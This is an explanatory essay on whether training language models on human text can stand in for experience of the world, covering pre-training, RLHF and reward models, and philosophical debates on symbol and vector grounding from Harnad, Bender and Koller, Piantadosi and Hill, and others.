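# Can training on human text stand in for experience of the world, and what does human feedback add?

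## What is being asked: text, experience and human feedback

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It is trained in two broad stages. It first learns to predict text that people have written, and its developers then adjust it, partly by using people's judgements of its answers. Humans instead learn most things by seeing, touching and acting, and they pick up language while doing so. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how much of what experience provides can also come from text, and about whether human feedback supplies any of the rest.

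A model trained only on text, such as recipes, botany, seed catalogues and novels, will produce statements that lemons are yellow and sour, that their skin is waxy and slightly pitted, and that their juice stings in a cut. The model itself has had no sensory contact with a lemon. What could it know of a lemon's taste, colour or feel?

That depends on what "know" means, and the word can raise at least three separate questions. One is how much of the information a person gets by handling lemons a model can recover from what people have written about them. This is a matter of degree, and researchers can test it by checking whether a model places the colour of a lemon nearer to a canary's than to a carrot's, or whether it ranks lemon juice, vinegar and milk by sourness as people do. Some facts about lemons appear in print constantly, but others, such as how far the skin gives before the juice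 comes, hardly ever do, because everyone who has squeezed a lemon already knows them.

Reference is a separate question, about whether the word "lemon" in a model's output, or the internal state that produces it, is about lemons. Ink on a shopping list is about lemons because somebody wrote it with lemons in mind and somebody else will read it that way. Even if a model answered every question about lemons correctly, its output might be about lemons only because its readers connect it to the fruit.

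Then there is felt experience: whether sourness is like anything for the system.

In ordinary life these three can easily occur separately. A pH meter gives precise information about acidity, but nobody thinks it tastes anything. A baby with a slice of lemon gets the full sensation and has no word for it. For this reason, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) discuss only reference in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that a language model's internal states can be about things in the world, but that this would not show that the model understands language or has a mind. The separation also matters for interpreting evidence. If a text-only model describes sourness well, that is some evidence about the information it has recovered but very little about felt experience, because human writing is full of first-person reports of taste, and a good predictor of that writing would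 reproduce them whether or not it felt anything.

### Learning to predict text

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors for all the tokens so far through its layers to calculate how probable each token in the vocabulary is to come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token the writer actually used becomes a little more probable in that context. The program repeats this across the whole body of text.

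The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the training text contains "Lemons taste very sour." and the model has reached "Lemons taste". It gives "very" a probability of 0.25, then "sour" 0.5, then the full stop 0.8. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22. They add up to 2.30, which is the negative logarithm of 0.1, the probability of the whole continuation (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8). If the next adjustment raises the probability of "sour" from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss on that token falls from 0.69 to 0.51. If the model had been confidently wrong and given "sour" a probability of only 0.01, the loss on that token would have been 4.6.

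A small reduction in loss per word makes a long text much more probable under the model. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that cutting the loss per word by ΔL multiplies the probability of a text of n words by e^(nΔL). A reduction of 0.01 per word therefore makes a 1,000-word passage about 22,000 times as probable.

Anything that helps a model predict the next token lowers its loss, whether it is grammar, spelling or a fact about rivers, so the model can pick up knowledge that nobody set out to teach it. Hanada gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and had not trained to answer questions. Asked which river is associated with Rome, it produced "the Tiber". It got only about 4% of the whole test right, but about 63% of the questions in the 1% where it was most confident. Current models are far better at this, but they learn facts from pre-training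 in the same way.

Prediction also shapes the vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "lemon" is close to "lime" and far from "carburettor". Directions in the space can carry meaning too. Word2Vec, an early and much simpler method, learned a vector for each word from its neighbours in text. Subtracting its vector for "Paris" from the one for "France" and adding the one for "Rome" gives roughly the vector for "Italy".

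The loss compares the model's prediction with the text of a document, not with a real lemon. If every document in the collection described lemons as sweet, training would make "sweet" the probable word, and the loss would fall as it does now. Real documents mostly describe lemons as sour because people have tasted them. Much of the disagreement about text-only models is over how far this indirect link to experience can stand in for experience itself.

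Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. This is not quite the same as answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through later training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models supplied the name, but the later training changed how the model used it in its response.

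### Adding human judgements

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Its best-known part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which a model learns to produce answers that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became standard. The OpenAI team started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to provide the human input.

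First, the contractors wrote good responses to requests, and the model learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but on answers written for this purpose rather than on whatever people happened to publish.

Next come comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors saw between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. These pairs serve to fit a reward model, which is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number r for any prompt and answer. The fitting rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

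P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any difference z into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, a reward model might score two answers to the question of how to pick a ripe lemon. Answer A, which says to feel for a slight give under the thumb, scores 1.5, and answer B, which talks only about price, scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. If the contractor did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor chose B, the loss is 1.31, and fitting pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores. This suits human raters, who find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one consistently.

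The raters' judgments are still noisy. Any two of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The contractors were also judging on behalf of others, since the people who wrote the prompts were mostly OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mainly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

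Reinforcement learning comes last. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this goes wrong. The reward model assigns a number to any string of tokens, including strings unlike anything the raters ever saw, and a model that chases the number hard enough can end up writing nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

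r(x, y) − β · log[ p_new(y | x) / p_start(y | x) ]

where p_new is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and p_start the probability that the starting model gave it. If the model has become ten times as likely to write some answer, that answer pays a penalty of 2.3β. The constant β sets the exchange rate. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small one gives it more freedom to pursue reward. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

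Two features of this arrangement bear on whether feedback resembles experience. First, the roughly 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement stage carried no human labels. The scores came from the reward model, which had been trained on earlier human choices, so human opinion reached the language model only indirectly. Second, the model's answer does not affect what it encounters next in the training episode. Lambert contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a thermostat that switches on the heating makes the room warmer at the next step. In standard RLHF, the model answers one prompt, receives one number and moves on to an unrelated prompt. Developers can repeat the cycle by gathering new comparisons on the improved model, which lets its answers influence later training to some extent, but most of the comparisons in the 2022 work came from models that had only imitated example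 answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to remove the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable than under the starting model. It optimizes the same objective, reward minus drift.

### The learner with only a dictionary

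The suspicion that words need something besides other words to have meaning is older than language models. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad raised it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* against the AI of the time, which consisted largely of programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Such a program handles each symbol purely by its shape. People can interpret the results as statements about horses or chess, but that meaning comes from people, just as the meaning of print in a book comes from those who write and read it. Harnad asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself.

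Harnad illustrated the difficulty with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one string of characters and find another, whose characters they would have to look up in turn. Harnad thought the task difficult but did not rule it out. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient languages and secret codes, and he attributed their success to already having a first language and experience of the world. Someone learning Chinese from the dictionary as a *first* language would have neither. The entry for "lemon" would lead to the entries for "sour", "yellow" and "fruit", and those would lead to other entries or back again, but never to an actual lemon. Harnad called this the "symbol/symbol merry-go-round" and believed that nobody could get off it using the dictionary alone. His solution was to tie a stock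 of elementary words to categories learned through the senses.

A language model's position differs somewhat from this learner's. Its training text goes far beyond definitions and includes people bargaining, complaining and giving directions. Patterns of use have also shaped its vectors, so they are not arbitrary marks like the symbols in older programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept both points but think a version of the puzzle remains, because a vector's relations to other vectors do not by themselves connect it to anything else. They call this the vector grounding problem, and their answer is based on what training selects a model's internal states to do.

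### Five senses of "grounding"

In this debate, "grounding" means whatever connects a word or an internal state to something beyond other words. Other fields use the term more loosely, and people who argue about whether language models are "grounded" sometimes have different connections in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of connection.

Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, as both the name "Paris" and a map of Paris are connected to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word or concept to a system's own perceptions and movements. For someone who plays football, the word "football" goes with the motion of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a boot on the ball. Relational grounding connects words to each other, as when a child learns "bachelor" by way of "unmarried" and "man". Communicative grounding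 is the work two speakers do to check that they have understood each other, for instance when one asks the other to repeat a garbled sentence. Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of information. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, had it in the sense that it checked a patient's symptoms against a base of medical facts and rules.

On this scheme, a text-only model has plenty of relational grounding but no sensorimotor grounding. Communicative grounding is harder to place. RLHF puts people and the model in some sort of exchange, but in the standard procedure the rater ranks finished answers and has no chance to ask what the model meant. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's problem, because the other kinds only connect one representation to another. Even a mental picture of a lemon has to be connected to lemons somehow,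 so adding pictures to words doesn't solve the problem. Harnad didn't think sensory representations needed a further connection, because he took the link between an object and its trace on the senses to be plainly causal. The two accounts disagree most sharply about whether a system can have referential grounding without any sensorimotor grounding.

### The text-only model as a test case

The leading models of 2026 learn from images and outcome rewards as well as from text and human ratings. An outcome reward depends on a result, such as a passed test or a checked proof, rather than on a rater's opinion. RLHF is now, in Lambert's words, "just one piece of post-training", and reinforcement learning of all kinds takes up a growing share of the computing that goes into the strongest models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about their paper of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière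 point to robot systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on pictures, language and records of the robot's own posture and movements.

The text-only model has become mainly a test case for what language contributes. If a model has been trained on captioned photographs of lemons, it is hard to tell whether its competence with "yellow" comes from the pictures or the captions. Any such competence in a model trained only on text must come from the text.

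Four views have serious defenders. Some linguists and cognitive scientists hold that text alone cannot give words their meaning, because a learner exposed only to the forms of language never encounters what they refer to. Others hold that human writing is already connected to the world, because people who perceive and act in the world produced it, and that a model trained on this writing inherits the connection. A third group holds that human feedback connects a model's internal states to things in the world by selecting those states for getting the things right. Finally, some AI researchers hold that a learner needs its own experience of acting and observing the results, which no amount of other people's reports can replace.

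## The view that text alone cannot give words their meaning

The idea that thinking depends on sensing is far older than computers. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding*, quotes Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume in support of it, including Aquinas's remark that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. Critics of text-only models make a narrower claim about words. They hold that a system given only text cannot learn what the text is about, and that more text would not help because text does not contain what is missing.

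### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known version of the argument. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They begin with two definitions. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the tongue. Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. They write this relation as a set of pairs:

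M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding e means recovering i from it. For example, someone can say "Pass me the lemon" to convey a wish for the lemon, and neither the wish nor the lemon is a piece of language.

Listeners usually get from an expression (e) to the speaker's intent (i) in two steps. They first identify the expression's standing meaning, which is the same every time it is used, and then combine it with what they know about the situation to guess what the speaker wants. One of Bender and Koller's examples is the advice never to ask "two China trips" to the same party. The listener has to work out that a "China trip" here is a person who has recently been to China.

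The next premise is that a language model trains only on form. Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, so their argument concerns pre-training and not what developers do afterwards. They add that intents and standing meanings connect words to things outside language, and that the forms alone do not show which things. They conclude that such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

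They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk over a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

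The octopus manages small talk well because its replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. At most, it can notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. This may satisfy A, but only because A reads meaning into it. Later, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because a useful answer requires connecting words to actual sticks and bears. They tried the bear question on GPT-2 and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

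Bender and Koller also use the story to predict that a learner exposed only to form will eventually show that it doesn't understand. They think the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply to avoid this, because people always have new things to say.

That prediction has failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current models give plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult, and that a superintelligent octopus should do better still. Training on text produces models that can handle new requests, so memorising was never the only alternative to grasping meanings. Today's chatbots have also been trained on human feedback and often images, which puts them outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model. But the feedback probably didn't teach them facts about rope, because raters mostly rank answers that the model can already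 write.

The point about meaning still holds even if the octopus gives good advice about catapults. Such advice shows that the octopus has recovered a lot of information about how ropes and coconuts behave, but it does not settle whether the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that A might never detect. They grant that its messages still seem meaningless, though they go on to argue against that intuition.

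Bender and Koller considered a similar case in machine translation, where some systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. They could also say that answering questions about catapults does not require understanding. But each time they make this exception for a task, we can predict less about what a model will be unable to do from its lack of meaning in their sense.

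Bender and Koller's definition also relies heavily on intentions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, relate it to an older distinction between what an expression means in a language and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. Someone could agree that the octopus cannot tell what A wants and still think it has learned part of what "rope" means in English. Bender and Koller deny that it has learned even this, because they think a word's meaning in a language must also connect it to things. Their argument would therefore work much the same without communicative intent. It depends mainly on the premise that form carries no usable information about the things it describes, which defenders of the next view reject.

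Bender and Koller also draw on research into how children learn language. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Bender and Koller conclude that children need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. The children watching television had pictures and sounds along with the words but nobody responding to them, so these results do not show that sensory input by itself is better than text.

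### What a learner can get from assertions

In their second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the code on GitHub written in the programming language Java, but giving it no compiler and no examples of program output. They then ask it to run a program. They agree that this test is unfair and say that is their point, because the code does not include information on how to execute it.

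Some of Bender and Koller's colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which are short checks that a program works. If a file sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3, a reader can infer something about what setting a variable does. The pair replied that this helps only a learner built to recognise and interpret unit tests, and that such a learner already has partial grounding.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They gave the learner a generous version of unit tests. It can check whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and the result is always correct. It must build a representation of each expression from a finite number of these checks. A second program, which cannot run checks, must then be able to determine from two representations and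 a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. A class of languages can be emulated if one learner can do this for every language in the class.

Their first theorem is that emulation is possible when a language is strongly transparent, meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. For example, to represent the sum 2+2, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and checks whether each one equals 2+2. The first match is 4, the fifth string, so the learner represents 2+2 as 5. It also represents 3+1 as 5, but 2+3 as 6. Comparing these positions shows whether two sums are equal, even though the learner was never told what a number is.

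Most languages are not like this. In Python, x can be 3 in one program and 7 in another, and in English the word "it" refers to different things in different sentences. For their second theorem, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages based on Python. Each has a fixed value M, either a whole number or infinity, that the learner is not given. The programs in each language involve a number n, and the learner has to represent the test "n < M" and the constant "True" so that the second program can determine, for every n, whether they have the same value.

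Suppose M is infinite and the learner tries n = 3, 10 and 50. The test matches "True" each time, and the learner builds its representations from those results. If M were 51, the results and the representations would be the same. But at n = 60 the test is true if M is infinite and false if M is 51. The second program receives the same representations and context in both cases, so it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. Trying more values does not help, because M could always be one more than the largest n tried.

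The proof depends on strict conditions. The learner has no prior knowledge of M and must be right for every one of infinitely many values of n. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. Their definition also allows no mistakes, though people who understand a language often make them. It treats the value of an expression as depending only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of "that lemon is ripe" depends on the lemon itself. Merrill and colleagues expect this to make natural language harder to learn than their examples, but they do not claim to have proved anything about natural language.

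A learner with experience would do no better in their example. Even if it could run the programs and watch the output, each run would test only one value of n, so it could never rule out that M was a little larger than the last number it tried. The theorem therefore shows a limit on finite evidence of any kind, so it gives no reason to think experience would succeed where text fails.

The evidence for ordinary language is more favourable to text. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite later work by Merrill and others (2024) as concrete evidence that language models can learn from patterns of co-occurrence whether one sentence entails another. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) warned that scepticism about what future models could understand might be premature. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language,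 but thought it far from obvious that the models would.

Still, being able to tell that 2+2 and 3+1 are equal is different from knowing what four is. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists in referring to things in the world, a system with no grounding lacks meaning, however well it emulates it.

### The first thousand words

Stevan Harnad's objection concerns this remaining gap, so it applies even if the octopus makes no mistakes. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A learner grounds a word directly by learning, through trial, error and correction, to do the right thing with the right kind of object. A toddler who bites into a lemon expecting an orange is corrected immediately. After a few such mistakes, she notices features that distinguish the two fruits, such as the lemon's paler skin and pointed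 ends. Harnad thinks that once she can tell lemons from other things, learning what people call them is trivial.

Indirect grounding gives a new word meaning through words the learner has already grounded. A Buddha's hand is a citrus fruit that smells like a lemon and splits into long yellow fingers. Someone who has never seen one could probably pick it out at a market after reading that sentence, because they already know lemons and fingers from experience.

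A learner does not need to ground many words directly. Someone who knows "sour", "yellow" and "fruit", for example, can work out "lemon" from its definition. Harnad and his colleagues have analysed dictionaries as networks in which each word links to the words that define it. The smallest set of words from which all the others in a dictionary can be learned through definitions, which Harnad calls a minimal grounding set, can have as few as about 1,000 words. These are among the words children learn earliest.

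On this account, a text-only model has not grounded any word in the set, so it is stuck like the learner with only a dictionary. In *Vector Grounding* (2023), a blog post by Harnad, an unnamed correspondent suggests that other people's experience grounds models indirectly, as it grounds a blind person's knowledge of colour. Harnad replies that blind people ground what they hear in their own experience, through their other senses, and that a model has nothing comparable.

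On Harnad's account, a language model's explanations can be useful without being evidence that its words are grounded, because the words in a definition have to be grounded for the learner but not for the source. Someone can learn what a Buddha's hand is from a printed dictionary, and Harnad thinks people learn from a language model in the same way.

Harnad relates this to two versions of the Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person. In T2, the machine has to match everything a normal human can do with words. In T3, it must also match what people do with their senses and bodies, so it has to be a robot that can recognise, handle and use the things it talks about, such as a lemon. Harnad regards language models as T2 systems that pass by cheating, because they draw on far more text than a human could read, written by people whose words are grounded. He compares this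 text to crib notes and thinks Turing would have dismissed passing the test this way if he had considered it.

Harnad's comparison with crib notes is only partly convincing. A student copying from notes cannot answer a question the notes do not cover, but a model often can. Harnad's explanation is that language already stores what people know in sentences, which a model can break up and recombine. That may well be how models do it, but it implies that they recover much of the information people have put into writing. His comparison is a stronger objection to the idea that passing T2 shows how people understand language. A machine could pass by using an enormous record of human speech that no child has, so its success would be little evidence of how children learn.

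### Circumventing the problem or cheating

Harnad was responding to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), and he largely agrees with its argument. The paper compares two ways a person can get from a question to a claim about the world. The person can consult what other people have written and interpret it, or ask a language model and interpret its output. People also have a direct connection to the world through experience, but the model does not, and the user always has to make the step from its output to a claim about the world.

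Floridi and colleagues then define when the second route works. For a person's situation h, the model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideal reader could draw from reliable human sources, and P_AI(h) is the set that a user draws from the model's answer. Suppose the sources support the claims that lemons are sour and that they contain citric acid. An answer that gives only the first claim is sound, because the sources support it. If the answer adds that lemons grow underground, it is unsound, and Floridi and colleagues call this a hallucination. Soundness is judged against human writing, not against lemons themselves, so a model that repeated a mistake found in all the sources would give a sound but false answer.

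They conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by exploiting content that humans have already grounded. The formal framework describes this dependence clearly, but it cannot show that the model's own states fail to refer to anything, because it is built on the assumption that the user does all the interpreting. Someone who thought a model's internal states were about lemons would draw the diagram differently.

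Harnad agrees that the models lack grounding but rejects the word "circumvent" because it suggests that they have got past the problem by another route. He thinks they have only got past the test. He also thinks the arrow that stands for experience in the framework leaves too much out, since grounding requires the ability to do things with objects as well as to receive inputs from them and name them. The two sides hardly differ over what the models can do. Floridi and colleagues mainly want to know when people can rely on a model to access human knowledge, and they recommend better data, tools and checking so that more of its answers are sound. Harnad wants an explanation of how words come to mean something to whoever uses them.

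### Would a record of every sensation be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to Harnad that sensory representations also need a connection to the world. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them that only referential grounding is relevant to the vector grounding problem, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that adding pictures to a model would be enough. It works less well against Harnad, who in *Vector Grounding* describes grounding as a connection between words and their referents, rather than between words and mental images. A speaker has this connection by being able to recognise and handle the referents, for example by picking up an actual lemon when asked for one. Harnad still has to explain why only this ability can provide the connection, when on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account a suitable training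 history could provide it too.

Suppose engineers build a sensorigraph, a device that records every signal from a person's eyes, ears, skin and muscles. They record millions of people over whole lifetimes and train a network to predict the next reading, much as a language model predicts the next token. The recordings would contain a great deal that people never write down, but they would reach the network as long sequences of numbers, just as text does. If text cannot ground words because it is only data, these recordings cannot either, and it is hard to see how the signals in a person's nerves could.

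Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or records of where people look, so they need to explain why pixels can supply what sentences cannot. One possible answer is that a photograph of a lemon resembles a lemon and the word does not, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the resemblance, rather than the data's sensory origin, would then provide the grounding. In a 2026 blog post, they add that a model that receives pixels still needs the right learning history before its states represent anything beyond patterns in pixels.

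Harnad's position is less vulnerable, because he requires action. A network trained on the recordings would have data from millions of people squeezing lemons, including their mistakes, but it would never have squeezed one too hard itself and had to adjust. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, its states could still be about lemons, provided training had selected them for carrying information about lemons. Harnad would require the system to pick out a lemon and do something with it.

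## The view that human writing is already tied to the world

Bender and Koller's octopus has access only to the forms of messages, but the people who wrote those messages live among coconuts and bears. Many philosophers and AI researchers think human writing is therefore already connected to the world, and that a model trained on it can inherit those connections without seeing or touching anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

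Defenders of the view make three separate arguments. The first is that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which text reveals. The second is that a model's internal geometry can mirror the structure of the world. The third is that words keep their reference as they pass from one user to the next, so a model's words refer to things because they come from human writing.

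### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. "Justice" and "wit" mean something, although nobody can point to what they refer to. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such instrument exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends less on objects than it seems to. A stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a pheromone as one. People know the word without having considered all of these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the objects cannot determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that the post will deliver it. The meaning depends on links with "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and it changes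 when they do. When credit cards became a form of payment, for example, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. A standard example, from the philosopher Ned Block, is the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately. Most people who use it cannot say what mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about mass still have meaning. On this theory, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings, because its training data and objective do not show this. Text is a good source of these relations because people used their concepts to produce it.

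Harnad could accept most of these examples, since he requires direct grounding only for a basic stock of words. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense to someone who already knows what aphids and accordions are. To answer him, Piantadosi and Hill need an example of a network of concepts that has meaning even though none of it connects to anything outside the network.

Lyre (2024) argues in *Understanding AI* that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has acquired the meaning of the chess pieces. A bishop is simply the piece that moves and captures along diagonals, and it does not stand for anything in the world. But this argument works because the rules of chess settle everything about a bishop. People use "lemon" to talk about a fruit, and the word's relations to "sour" and "juice" do not fully determine that use.

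Piantadosi and Hill concede part of this. They treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, relevant to some words but not others. They accept that the octopus lacks parts of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, and that perceiving and acting may lead to the richest understanding. But they claim that such additions enrich a meaning that already exists, just as "water" meant something before anyone knew its chemical composition.

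Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that Block's version of the theory included a concept's links to sensory input and behaviour. A text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense, so at best it has part of a concept's role. They also mention an older difficulty, which is that if a word's meaning is its place in a whole network, any change to the network could change every meaning in it. Two people who disagreed about the price of postage might then mean different things by "stamp".

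### Structure, and Newman's objection

Proponents of the structural argument try to derive reference from relations. If the distances among a model's colour vectors follow the similarities among the colours, the vectors form a kind of map. Researchers have reported such matches for colours and for places. Lyre calls this a second-order similarity, because the vector for "yellow" is related to the other vectors much as yellow is related to the other colours, although the vector itself is not yellow. He compares the whole body of human text to a mirror of the world and thinks that a model gains an indirect causal grounding by extracting the world's structure from that text. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the work of the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who argues that the question is empirical and that researchers should find out whether a model's representations have the structure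 that grounding is supposed to provide.

The standard objection to such arguments is that structure alone fits too many things. The mathematician Max Newman published it in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell.

Red, yellow, green and blue can be arranged in a ring so that each hue is similar to its two neighbours and unlike the hue opposite. Red is then similar to yellow and blue but unlike green. If a model has four internal states, A, B, C and D, with exactly this pattern of distances, any of the four could stand for red, and either of the two states next to red could stand for yellow. Green must then go opposite red, and blue must take the remaining place. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 labellings, out of 24 possible ones, that preserve every similarity. Nothing in the pattern favours a labelling in which A is red and C is green over one in which A is green and C is red.

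The seasons also form a ring, with summer next to spring and autumn and opposite winter, so the same four states fit the seasons in eight ways too. Newman argued more generally that a person can make any four objects, such as the coins in someone's pocket, into a ring by listing which pairs count as neighbours. Unless something restricts which relations count, the claim that a model shares a structure with part of the world means little more than that the part has enough members.

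One reply is that real structure is uneven. If the gap between blue and red is wider than the other three gaps, only two of the eight labellings still fit, the correct one and a mirror image that swaps blue with red and green with yellow. If all four gaps differ, only the correct one fits. A vocabulary of thousands of words, with different distances between different pairs, will have very few symmetries.

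Machine translation provides some evidence for this view. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes methods that match the word vectors of two languages without any translated examples. One network learns to map vectors from one language into the other's space, while a second is trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from the genuine ones, until it no longer can. The method requires the two geometries to be similar and uneven enough that one alignment fits better than the others. Søgaard concludes that the models have learned more than relations among the words of one language.

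This still only connects vectors to other vectors. Søgaard therefore separates weak reference, a connection to some other representation of the world such as a set of images, from strong reference, a connection to the world itself. He claims evidence only for the weak kind. He argues against Newman that the measure of distance inside a model is fixed, so nobody can redefine it to create a match. That excludes invented relations in the model but not in the world, where someone could still invent one by listing pairs of coins. His requirement that a world model contain recognisable relations, such as distance in space or time, does more to exclude invented ones. He adds that the match between models and the world is only approximate, but this does not help, because approximate matches are easier to find than exact ones.

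### Whether the model uses the structure

Unevenness reduces the number of matches, but a match could still be a coincidence. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets out a further condition that most defenders of structural accounts accept. The system has to use the correspondence, and this use has to explain why the system succeeds at its task.

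Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, and the differences happened to match the distances between some towns. The colours would not represent those distances, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Language models do seem to respond to some relations between their vectors. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capital cities. A model that answered "Warsaw" for Poland did so by adding a particular vector to its internal state. When the experimenters added the same vector at a point where the model was going to produce "China", the model tended to shift towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the full mechanism must be more complicated.

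The relation between the vectors could correspond to the relation between countries and their capitals, or to the way people use the words for them in text. The experiment does not show which, because the two normally agree. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about Poland's capital, but it would still be the best prediction of what people will write, and pre-training rewards the best prediction. Williams thinks a pre-trained model could still use real geography to predict text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then make a plausible mistake. It could also rely on word statistics throughout.

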